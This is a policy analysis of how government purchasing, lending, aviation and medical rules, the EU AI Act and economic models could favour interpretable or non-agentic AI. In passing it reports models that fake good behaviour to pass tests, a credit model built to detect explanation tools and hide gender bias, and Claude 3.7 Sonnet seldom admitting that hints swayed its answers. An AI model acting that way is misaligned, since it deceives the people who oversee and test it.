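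M-26-04 suggests that a government can impose common terms on its AI suppliers within a few months. But the terms concern the model's answers rather than its design. A developer can try to comply by training an existing model a little more or changing its standing instructions, so the policy creates no particular demand for alternative designs. It comes closer to doing so by letting agencies ask about features that show where an answer came from, which would suit a model such as Steerling-8B that traces its outputs to training data.

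Low prices make it even harder for an alternative to win contracts. Hickok reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply its Grok model for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and that OpenAI had a $1 contract. The companies presumably hope to gain users and sell them more later. A small developer that has to recover its costs cannot match these prices. Switching also becomes more expensive once officials have built their work around a nearly free model.

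### Counting opacity as a cost

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that, for high-stakes uses, agencies comparing bids treat a poor understanding of a system's inner workings as part of its cost. An agency could then choose a more expensive model over a cheaper one that is less well understood.

For example, an opaque system might cost $10 million and an interpretable one $12 million. Suppose the agency expects that a serious fault in either system would cost $10 million if nobody could explain it. It puts the chance of such a fault at 30% for the opaque system and 5% for the interpretable one, so it adds $3 million to the opaque system's bid and $0.5 million to the other. The interpretable system wins, at $12.5 million against $13 million. If the chance for the opaque system were only 15%, it would win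 at $11.5 million.

The result therefore depends on a number that agencies cannot yet estimate well. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that the policy requires ranking systems by how interpretable they are, which is currently difficult. It suggests that NIST, the national standards institute, could start to develop measures. It also lists advance market commitments as one way to fund interpretability, but doesn't propose a size or a specification for them.

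The proposal covers both new designs and research on understanding ordinary models. A large company that studied its opaque model thoroughly might therefore win the preference without changing how it built the model. That could still be useful to the agency, but it would do little to support designs that are interpretable from the start.

Without a ranking, agencies could test whether explanations help their staff. A benefits office might give caseworkers 100 decisions to review, with deliberate errors in 20 of them. If caseworkers caught 16 of the errors with one system's explanations and 11 with another's, the office would have a reason to pay more for the first. The test would work for any design, and explanations that merely sound convincing would be less likely to pass it.

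### The dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also use their purchasing power to press a supplier to loosen its own safety limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

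On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said military contractors could no longer do business with the company, and designated it a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label to address threats such as sabotage, and it lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

The government argues that the armed forces, not a private company, should decide how to use their tools within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to gain a veto over military operations. Officials also said they could not trust the company not to secretly alter its model. Joel Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military faces uncertainty when the supplier of a critical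 system reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that current law was not written with AI-enabled surveillance in mind. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. The limits existed only in the contract. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not see how the department used it, change it or shut it down.

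The courts have disagreed so far. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She said the department was free to choose another supplier, but that this did not justify such broad measures.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive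 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

Claude's opacity counted against Anthropic at the appeal hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". In the California case, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. If opacity is a reason to distrust a supplier, it is a reason to distrust all the leading ones, and it strengthens the case for buying interpretable systems.

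A non-agentic design like Scientist AI might be less welcome because it would sometimes decline to answer, which is close to what the court's majority feared. Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. When a large customer wants fewer limits, competition between suppliers can make the limits harder to keep.

The dispute also gives some idea of how much influence a government has. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but the company feared losing billions in 2026 revenue if it could no longer do business with federal agencies and defence contractors. That estimate may be high, since Anthropic had a reason to emphasise its losses in a lawsuit. Anthropic still kept both limits, which suggests that even the threat of very large losses may not change a supplier's mind.

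### When public demand is large enough

Government purchases can shape an AI design if they are large enough to repay its development cost. At a 40% margin, a fully spent $200 million agreement would cover $80 million of development, even with no private customers. That is too little for a leading general-purpose model but could be plenty for a narrow one.

The best opportunities are in work that only governments do. Courts are the main customers for programs such as COMPAS, and a court system could require every bidder to supply a model that defendants can check. A model as simple as Rudin's three rules would cost very little to develop. Governments are also the main buyers of software that checks benefit claims or controls weapons.

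Where the government is a minor customer, it can mostly speed up changes that other buyers also want. Banks and hospitals may want to trace a model's reasoning for their own purposes, so a public requirement for traceable reasoning could spread as separate logins did. A requirement for a general assistant with no ability to act would probably fail as the A1 rating did. Most companies would buy something else, and agencies would ask for exemptions.

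A government can increase its influence by requiring contractors to use safer AI in their work for the government. The requirement would have a firmer legal basis if it applied to all suppliers and covered only government work. Judge Lin found that the law on supply-chain risks did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

Suppliers also need the demand to last. A company that takes three years to develop a model cannot rely on a memorandum that expires in two, or on a requirement that officials routinely waive. A binding commitment to buy is safer for the company, and several governments could share the cost, as they did for the pneumococcal vaccine. Canada and Germany, for instance, could promise to buy AI guardrails that pass a specified test. LawZero would have to compete with other developers for those sales.

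## Can standards and sector rules reserve a place for interpretable or narrow systems?

Some rules already favour simple, narrow or predictable systems, mostly by accident. American lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit, aircraft makers have to account for every piece of safety-critical software, and makers of medical software need permission for a stated use. These rules protect narrow systems fairly well but interpretable ones much less, because a firm can usually meet a duty to explain by adding an explanation to an opaque model.

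### Lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender that refuses an application to tell the applicant the specific main reasons. Under Regulation B, which sets out the details, the lender cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low.

A traditional scorecard makes it easy to explain why an applicant was denied credit, because it adds up points for each fact about the applicant. Suppose an applicant needs 200 points and gets 140. The official commentary on Regulation B lets the lender find the main reasons for the denial by comparing the applicant's points for each fact with those of either applicants who only just passed or all applicants.

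| | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 65 | 95 |
| Existing debt | 45 | 80 | 85 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 202 | 240 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, this applicant lost the most points on debt (35) and length of credit history (22). Compared with all applicants, the largest gaps are in debt (40) and payment record (35). So even with a readable model, the lender has some choice about which reasons to give, but anyone with the scorecard can check the arithmetic. With an opaque model, the lender needs a second method to estimate how much each fact mattered.

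From 2011, bank supervisors also expected banks to document their models and have independent experts challenge them, which is harder with a complex model. Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, later urged banks to be cautious with machine learning, especially in consumer lending, according to *Fed's Brainard wary of black box AI models in consumer credit*. But scorecards are also cheap and familiar, so the rules were probably not the only reason lenders kept them.

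Lenders may have given up a little accuracy. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight sets of loan data in *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring*. Several complex methods predicted default better than logistic regression, the standard technique behind scorecards. But Rudin's team entered an interpretable model in a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, and it was about as accurate as the best opaque models. Both results can be right, since a modern interpretable model may also beat an older scorecard.

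Small differences in default rates matter to a large lender. If it makes 100,000 loans and loses $6,000 on each default, reducing the default rate from 5% to 4.8% saves $1.2 million.

#### The present state of the guidance

Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, but much of the guidance on applying that duty to AI has been withdrawn. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders could not pick a reason from the bureau's sample form unless it accurately described why they had refused the applicant. The bureau withdrew its guidance on AI and credit refusals in May 2025, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, points out that the bureau did not question the content of the 67 documents it withdrew on the same day.

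Regulation B changed in July 2026. NCLC lists three major changes. None removes the duty to give reasons, but one ends liability under the Act for practices that look neutral and yet disadvantage a protected group. Lenders therefore have less reason to search their models for hidden discrimination, and the need for that search had been another argument for interpretable models.

Supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats complexity as a source of risk, but supervisors will not criticize banks merely for departing from the guidance. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. The American Banker commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would have to work out the risks of AI agents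 for themselves.

The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, partly filled that gap in November with a framework for its examiners. It suggests grading a system by the consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it, and how closely humans oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments might therefore rank as riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Such grading could help non-agentic systems more than interpretable ones.

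From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data an AI system used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This would let a customer spot a wrong income figure, but the bank could comply without knowing how its model weighed that figure.

### Explanations added afterwards

A common way to explain an opaque model is to change the facts of a case slightly, many times, and see how the answer changes. If a small reduction in debt turns many refusals into approvals, the explanation for the refusal is debt. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, work roughly like this.

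Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest firm could exploit the method. The altered cases often look unlike any real applicant, so a model can learn to recognise them. The researchers built a credit model that judged real applicants by gender alone but switched to an unrelated fact whenever it detected an altered case. LIME then mostly attributed the model's decisions to the unrelated fact. The deception worked less consistently against SHAP.

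Even honest firms have trouble explaining their models' predictions. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that popular methods often gave different explanations of the same prediction. The data scientists they interviewed had no agreed way to choose between the explanations.

Some of this disagreement arises because a decision can have more than one reasonable explanation. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has both high debt and a short credit history. An applicant with both would have passed if either had been different, so a lender could plausibly blame one, the other or both. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this is a serious problem when the firm and the applicant have opposing interests, because the firm can choose the explanation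 that suits it.

Many medical imaging tools produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the model. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight such methods on chest X-rays, checking for instance whether the maps changed when the researchers scrambled the model's learned settings. Every method failed at least one test. Networks trained specifically to locate the abnormality did better, which suggests that hospitals should buy systems trained for that task if they want to know where a problem is.

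If a lender asks a language model to explain a decision, a fluent answer doesn't prove that the model has given its real reasons. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better.

FinRegLab, an American research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers to test commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models. Some reliably identified important influences on a complex model's decisions, though no tool was best at everything. A well-chosen tool may therefore be good enough for many refusal letters. A regulator would still have to check the tool, a step that scorecards avoid because they don't need an explanation tool.

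### Aviation

Aircraft certification takes more than an explanation. Under the usual software standard, engineers start with written requirements, such as sounding a warning if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. They trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They also have to account for any code that serves no requirement.

A neural network that recognises runways does not fit this process. It may have millions of learned numbers, and no engineer can say which requirement each one serves. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed existing standards for compatibility with machine learning and set out what a new standard would need.

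The European regulator moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. A developer defines the conditions in which the system will work, for example daylight landings on paved runways in clear weather. It then has to show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and that the finished model performs well enough in them. The network can remain hard to interpret as long as its task is narrow and the evidence is good.

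In late 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications of this kind for AI that assists a person or works in a team with one. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns without labels. They leave reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI for later.

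New specifications for knowledge-based systems were less urgent because ordinary software certification already suits many programs with hand-written rules. These systems therefore have to wait, even though people can often read their rules. Hybrids are in a worse position. A design that combines a neural network with logical rules might be safer than the network alone, but the network alone would have the clearer path to approval.

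An industry committee formed in 2019 is writing a matching standard, ED-324. The first edition focuses on models that stop learning before they enter service. SAE International (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE, its European partner, listed a draft due by the end of the year. Even if the June target is met, the standard will have taken about seven years, which is a long time in AI, and a design the committee has not yet considered may have to wait years more.

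For now, these limits protect narrow systems with fixed behaviour from competition with general-purpose agents, which have no comparable path to certification. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scrutiny in engineered systems will probably give other ways of developing AI a chance to flourish. But the protection may not last, because EASA has already proposed a further concept paper on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the user may not be present.

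Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers AI systems unsuitable for such uses if nobody can understand or track how they make decisions. If regulators adopted this position, they would give interpretable designs an advantage but also exclude some opaque systems that might perform better in an emergency.

### Medical devices

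Medical regulation favours narrow systems because it allows each product for a stated purpose. For example, a company may ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to allow software for finding signs of a stroke on a brain scan. The permission does not extend to other diseases, however capable the software is.

In 2018, the FDA authorised its first autonomous AI diagnostic system, IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease caused by diabetes. In the main trial, it had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. Because the task was narrow, those thresholds could be set in advance and tested on about 800 people. Nobody could design such a trial for a system that answers any medical question.

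By July 2025 the FDA's public list held about 1,250 AI-enabled devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. These devices probably make up the largest regulated market for narrow AI. But most of them reached the market by being shown to be substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. This route is quicker for a familiar design than for a new one, so it may be hard to use for an unusual interpretable system.

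American law gives developers of some medical software a more direct incentive to make its reasoning readable. Software that advises health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A drug-dosing program that shows the guideline and patient data behind its advice might qualify. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so most of the AI devices on the FDA's list are excluded.

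General-purpose models have mostly stayed outside this system. When an FDA advisory committee met to discuss generative AI in November 2024, the agency had not authorised any device based on a large language model. A developer can avoid the question of authorisation by saying its product has no medical purpose. OpenAI, for example, launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. As a result, a narrow product may need a clinical trial to answer a medical question that people also ask an unregulated chatbot.

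Companies can also build a narrow product from a broader model. In 2025 the FDA cleared a rib-fracture detector that Aidoc built on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. The detector is approved for a narrow use, but the money spent on it supports the more general approach.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies similar ideas to many sectors. It imposes extra duties for "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who gets a loan, a job or a university place. Three of its articles deal most directly with whether people can understand and control a system.

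| Article | Main duty | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly | The developer |
| 14 | Let people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it | Mainly the developer |
| 86 | Explain the AI's role in a significant decision, and the main elements of that decision, to the person affected | The organisation using the system |

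The EU has delayed the main rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments, published in July 2026, are now in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, but it depends on which systems count as high-risk. The delay covers the rules that decide this, so Article 86 will probably have little effect before December 2027.

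In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data-protection law entitles people to an explanation of how an automated credit check actually used their data. The case concerned a woman in Austria who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after such a check. Giving people a complicated formula is not enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result may be. A firm can work that out for an opaque model by running it again with different data.

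Technical standards will determine much of what counts as "transparent enough", because a developer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. The EU postponed the duties partly to give the standards time to be ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. If the standards allow developers to use any reasonable explanation tool, articles 13 and 14 will create little demand for new designs.

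The Act gives some very simple systems an advantage. It does not count programs that only follow human-written rules as AI. A system for a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories, can also be exempt from the high-risk duties unless it profiles people. American bank supervisors likewise exclude simple arithmetic and many rule-based programs from their guidance on models. These exemptions help a firm that can solve its problem with a short set of rules, but not one that wants to build an interpretable language model.

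### Naming a design or requiring a result

None of these rules requires a firm to use an interpretable or non-agentic design. Governments generally try to specify what a product must achieve and let companies decide how to achieve it. World Trade Organization rules encourage this, since a country can easily use a detailed design requirement to keep out foreign products. Officials also seldom know which design will turn out best.

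A rule that requires a particular design can block better ones. American car headlights had to be standard sealed units until 1983, while European manufacturers developed other shapes and replaceable bulbs. A law that required today's concept bottlenecks, which make a model base its output on labelled concepts, might similarly hold back better interpretable models.

Industries can also shape such a rule to serve their own interests. In the early 1970s, American regulators limited how much sulphur dioxide a new coal plant could emit per unit of energy, and many plants could comply by burning cleaner coal from the western states. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal had a strong interest in changing this. In 1977 Congress required new plants to remove a percentage of the pollution, which in practice meant installing expensive scrubbers whatever coal they burned. A developer with a patented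 interpretability method would have a similar reason to lobby for a rule that only its method could meet.

Requiring a result avoids these problems only if the result can be measured. Volkswagen's diesel cars met their pollution limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test, but the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Coldicutt and colleagues warn that some AI models can also fake good behaviour to pass tests.

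Rare disasters are especially hard to test for. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion flight hours, a regulator would need about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to reach that total. This is why aviation regulators inspect how engineers build software as well as how it performs.

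A system's good record in one use is not enough to show that it is safe in another. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing argued that a flight-control system's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX. The system differed in important ways in the new aircraft, and two 737 MAXs crashed. Kroll and colleagues stress that safety depends on the whole organisation and its incentives, so even a fully interpretable component can be part of a dangerous system.

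Large companies influence the choice of tests as well as the design rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee writing the AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. Companies have expertise the committee needs, but they may also prefer tests that their existing products can pass.

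A regulator could test whether lenders give accurate reasons for refusing credit. It might take 1,000 refused applications, change the facts the lender gave as reasons to more typical values, and run the model again. If changing those facts reversed 800 refusals and changing the same number of other facts reversed only 200, the reasons would look genuine. An interpretable model should pass easily, but so might an opaque model with a good explanation tool. Requiring lenders to pass this test would protect applicants from false reasons without reserving the market for a particular design.

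Limits on autonomy are easier to write and check than requirements for interpretability. A bank examiner can find out whether a program has access to the payment system and test whether it waits for a person's approval, without understanding its neural network. Such limits restrict part of the design but leave developers free to build the rest however they like. Non-agentic systems may therefore gain more from regulation than interpretable ones, at least where the work is dangerous enough for people to accept waiting for approval.

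### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try a new product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. It is a niche that provides some shielding and, if the regulator gives useful advice, some nurturing. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital after joining it. The increase may partly reflect investors' trust in the regulator's selection, and it is not evidence that the products were safer.

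A sandbox can also help an opaque system. In 2017 the CFPB gave the lender Upstart a letter saying it had no present intention of acting against the company's machine-learning credit model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Upstart agreed to share its results, which showed 27% more approvals and 16% lower average interest rates than a traditional model. Upstart gave up the letter in 2022 so it could change its model without waiting for the bureau's review. Borrowers may well have benefited, but the arrangement reduced the pressure that had favoured simple scorecards.

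The AI Act requires every EU country to set up an AI sandbox by 2 August 2027, the current deadline according to VdA. Participating firms that follow the supervisor's guidance in good faith will not face fines under the Act, though they remain liable for any harm they cause. To help safer designs, a supervisor could plant errors in loan decisions and publish how many the staff caught with each system. If an interpretable system did well, a bank could use the results to justify buying it.

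## Should public money back an alternative or make the leading approach safer?

Public money for an alternative is most effective when the leading approach is not yet far ahead and buyers would accept the alternative. Safety work on the leading approach reaches people sooner, but nobody knows whether it will keep working as AI becomes more capable. Economists have modelled both choices, and they disagree because they make different assumptions about substitution, harm and learning.

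### The case for redirecting research

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy with a clean and a dirty technology. Each scientist chooses which one to improve and profits from selling better machines. For AI, the dirty technology would be the dominant approach and the clean one a safer design.

Scientists earn more where the market is larger, and an improvement is worth more if it builds on an advanced technology. Scarcity favors the lagging technology, which produces less and so sells its output at a higher price. If the two technologies are close substitutes, the leader's advantages outweigh that higher price. All research then goes to the leader, which is the dirty technology, and the gap keeps growing. Researchers therefore reinforce a lead much as buyers do in Arthur's model.

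The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch between the clean and dirty technologies. At an elasticity of 3, a 10% fall in the clean technology's relative price raises its relative use by about 37%. At that elasticity, if the dirty technology is twice as advanced, clean research earns only about 40% as much as dirty research. A government can make clean research more profitable than dirty research by adding a little over 150% to the profits from clean research.

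The subsidy can be temporary. While it lasts, every scientist works on the clean technology, so the dirty one does not improve. Once the clean technology has caught up, research on it is profitable without the subsidy.

Temporary intervention is enough only if the clean and dirty technologies are fairly close substitutes. With the values Acemoglu and colleagues use, the elasticity of substitution has to be at least 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, use of the dirty technology keeps growing even after all research has moved to the clean one, so the government has to intervene permanently. Below 1, the technologies are complements, and only an end to economic growth would prevent an environmental disaster.

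Acemoglu and colleagues expect a high elasticity of substitution for energy, since clean power can do the same work as dirty power. They note that the elasticity would be low if the clean option meant permanently using less energy. A non-agentic AI system that leaves customers to carry out the task themselves is rather like using less energy. An interpretable system for reading scans is a much closer substitute for an opaque one.

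The best policy in the model also taxes the dirty technology. The tax reduces the damage from using it today, while the subsidy changes what people will use later. A tax alone could do both, but it would have to be much higher. In one of the paper's examples, it starts 40 times as high as it would with a subsidy.

Delay makes the switch more expensive because the dirty technology keeps improving. The table uses the model's formulas with an elasticity of 3 and a 2% annual improvement in whichever technology receives the research.

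| Dirty technology's lead | Years of clean research needed to match one year of ordinary growth | Years for the clean technology to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 | 35 |
| 4 times | 6 | 70 |
| 8 times | 14 | 105 |

The cost of delay depends heavily on the assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay costs the equivalent of 8.5% of consumption if the technologies are very close substitutes and people care almost as much about the future as the present. If the technologies are less close substitutes and people care less about the future, the estimate falls to 0.04%.

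Car-industry patents from 80 countries provide evidence for the basic mechanism. Aghion's *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* reports that firms facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. It also reports that firms tended to keep working in the same direction as before.

The least realistic assumption for AI is that a subsidy moves every scientist to the alternative. No existing programme is large enough to halt work on the dominant approach, even in one country. If the dominant approach keeps improving as fast as the alternative, the gap never closes. A modest subsidy is therefore more likely to succeed in a narrow field, such as medical imaging, where it could attract a large share of the researchers.

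### Cleaning up the leader

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider research that makes the existing technology less polluting. Subsidies for this research can prevent a disaster too, but they have to be permanent because it never replaces the dirty technology. They also slow growth by taking scientists away from making machines more productive.

By this reasoning, governments would have to pay for safety research on the dominant approach for as long as people used it. The comparison is a little unfair to AI companies, which lose customers if their agents delete files or leak secrets. DARPA's AI Forge relies on companies taking over the research it starts. But companies have less reason to pay to prevent harm to people who are not their customers.

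Improving the leading approach can also weaken the alternatives. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) studies the American shale gas boom. Gas replaced coal and reduced emissions at first, but it also discouraged innovation in clean energy. In the paper's model of the US electricity sector, this loss of innovation significantly increases emissions in the long run. A somewhat safer version of today's AI could similarly satisfy hospitals and banks that would otherwise buy an alternative. That would be good if the improved version were safe enough, but bad if it only fixed the most visible faults.

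### Gans's case for backing a harmful leader

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) questions whether finding harm in the leading technology is a good reason to fund its rival. In the model, either of two new technologies may prove harmful, and people find out by using them. Research takes place in two rounds, and a success raises a technology's quality by one step.

Suppose each successful step adds 1 unit of quality, and a harmful technology does 1.5 units of damage however good it is. The leading technology has reached quality 1 and proved harmful. Using it would cause a net loss of 0.5, so society should abandon it as it stands. Another successful step would raise its quality to 2, and using it would then bring a net gain of 0.5 despite the harm.

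The rival has not had a success yet. One success would take it to quality 1, but it might be harmful too. If the chance of that is 40%, its expected harm is 0.6 and its expected net gain is 0.4, so the leader is the better investment. If the chance is 20%, the rival's expected gain is 0.7 and it is the better investment. The two are equal when the rival's chance of harm is one in three:

Break-even chance of harm = (harm − one step of quality) ÷ harm = (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5 = 1/3

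Gans would still divide the research between the two approaches, because extra effort on either one brings diminishing returns and different technologies suit different industries. The better investment would get the larger share.

In this example, the extra research makes the leading technology more useful but no less harmful. Gans's result therefore directly supports making AI more capable, and only indirectly supports safety research. Safety research that cut the harm from 1.5 to 0.5 would also turn the loss at quality 1 into a gain of 0.5, without making the technology more powerful.

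The result also depends on the rival being behind. If both technologies had reached quality 1 and only one had proved harmful, Gans would give the other most of the research. At the start, when nobody knows which is harmful, Gans would divide the research equally. Gans also finds that once one technology is ahead, researchers crowd into it more than they should, even if neither is harmful. The model therefore supports funding alternatives early and being more selective later.

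An alternative designed for safety should have a fairly low chance of harm. If that chance is 10%, one success would give the alternative an expected gain of 0.85. But Gans assumes that the same effort is equally likely to succeed on either technology. If a research project succeeds 80% of the time on the leader and 40% of the time on the alternative, the expected gains are 0.4 and 0.34, so the leader is ahead again. A funder has to consider both whether an alternative is safe and whether it will work.

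### Liability instead of bans

Gans also compares ways of discouraging a harmful technology. In the same example, with the leader at quality 1, a ban on research is the worst policy because firms keep using the harmful version and nobody can improve it. A ban on use prevents that harm, but it also blocks the quality 2 version, which would be worth having.

A tax of 1.5 does better. Firms stop using the technology when its quality is 1, because the tax then exceeds its value, and return to it when its quality is 2. But Gans assumes that a government can tax only proven harm, so firms use too much of an untested rival.

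Under liability, firms pay for harm after it happens. A firm considering the untested rival therefore has to allow for the chance of a large bill before the government knows whether the harm is real. In Gans's model, liability always does at least as well as the tax, and the tax at least as well as a ban on use.

Liability could steer buyers towards safer AI without officials having to choose a design. If an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million in damage, and a safer system has a 0.5% chance, the expected annual costs are $2 million and $500,000. A company liable for the damage should therefore be willing to pay up to $1.5 million a year more for the safer system, and its insurer might require it to use that system.

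Liability works only if the company can pay. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion in damage can cover at most 1% of it, so it has little financial reason to worry about the rest. Gans allows for limited liability in the model, but only for harm that a sufficiently good product could outweigh. Victims also have to prove what caused the damage, which may be difficult with an opaque system.

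Liability can discourage useful products too. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, which found that patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. A small developer of safer AI might find uncertain legal costs harder to bear than a large company would.

### If harm grows with ability

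The case for improving a harmful leading approach depends on its quality growing faster than its harm. The table shows the approach's net value under three assumptions. Gans's model stops at quality 2, and the last row extends the calculation beyond that.

| Leader's quality | Harm fixed at 1.5 | Harm fixed at 3 | Harm of 1.5 per unit of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −1 | −1 |
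| 3 | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

Gans accepts that the case for bans becomes stronger if the harm is too large for the available improvements to outweigh. In the other unfavourable case Gans discusses, harm grows in proportion to quality and starts out larger than the benefit, so every improvement makes things worse. More research on the leading approach's abilities would then be a mistake, but safety research would become more valuable. For example, if the benefit is 1 per unit of quality, reducing the harm from 1.5 to 0.5 per unit would raise the net value at quality 2 from −1 to +1.

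AI probably poses some harms that shrink as it improves and others that grow. A better model should misread fewer scans, but a model that helps criminals break into computers, or one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, can do more damage as it becomes more capable. Gans's argument therefore applies much better to ordinary errors than to misuse or loss of control.

### If society cannot go back

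Gans assumes that people can stop using a technology once they discover the harm. Suppose a technology brings 1 unit of benefit in each of two years, and has a 60% chance of also doing 2 units of harm a year. The expected result in the first year is a loss of 0.2. But using it widely that year reveals whether it is harmful, and society can stop if it is. There is a 40% chance that it is safe and brings another unit of benefit in the second year, which is an expected gain of 0.4. Over both years, the expected gain from trying the technology is 0.2.

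If nobody can stop using the technology, the second year also includes a 60% chance of losing 1, and the expected result over both years is a loss of 0.4. The case for fast adoption is therefore strongest when people can reverse it and can discover the harm only by using the technology. If a laboratory test could show during the first year whether the technology is harmful, waiting for the result would be better, with an expected gain of 0.4.

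Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that some industries cannot abandon a technology once they adopt it, that more capable technology can do more harm, and that society learns about the risk just by waiting. In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever occur, and if it does, it occurs after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the technology would be unable to abandon it, and the damage would be one to five times their output.

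If no disaster happens, the estimated chance of one gradually falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to start with the industries where harm would be smallest and expand as the estimate falls. By the formula for this policy, only about 3% of industries would use the technology after 20 years and 29% after 30, and full adoption would take about 40 years.

If the technology improves faster, it takes almost 60 years, because a faster-growing technology would do more damage in a disaster. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so waiting loses relatively little.

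These dates are illustrations, and they are especially late because of the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain very little. A technology that was already much more useful would justify faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse, and that using a technology in a few industries might help people learn.

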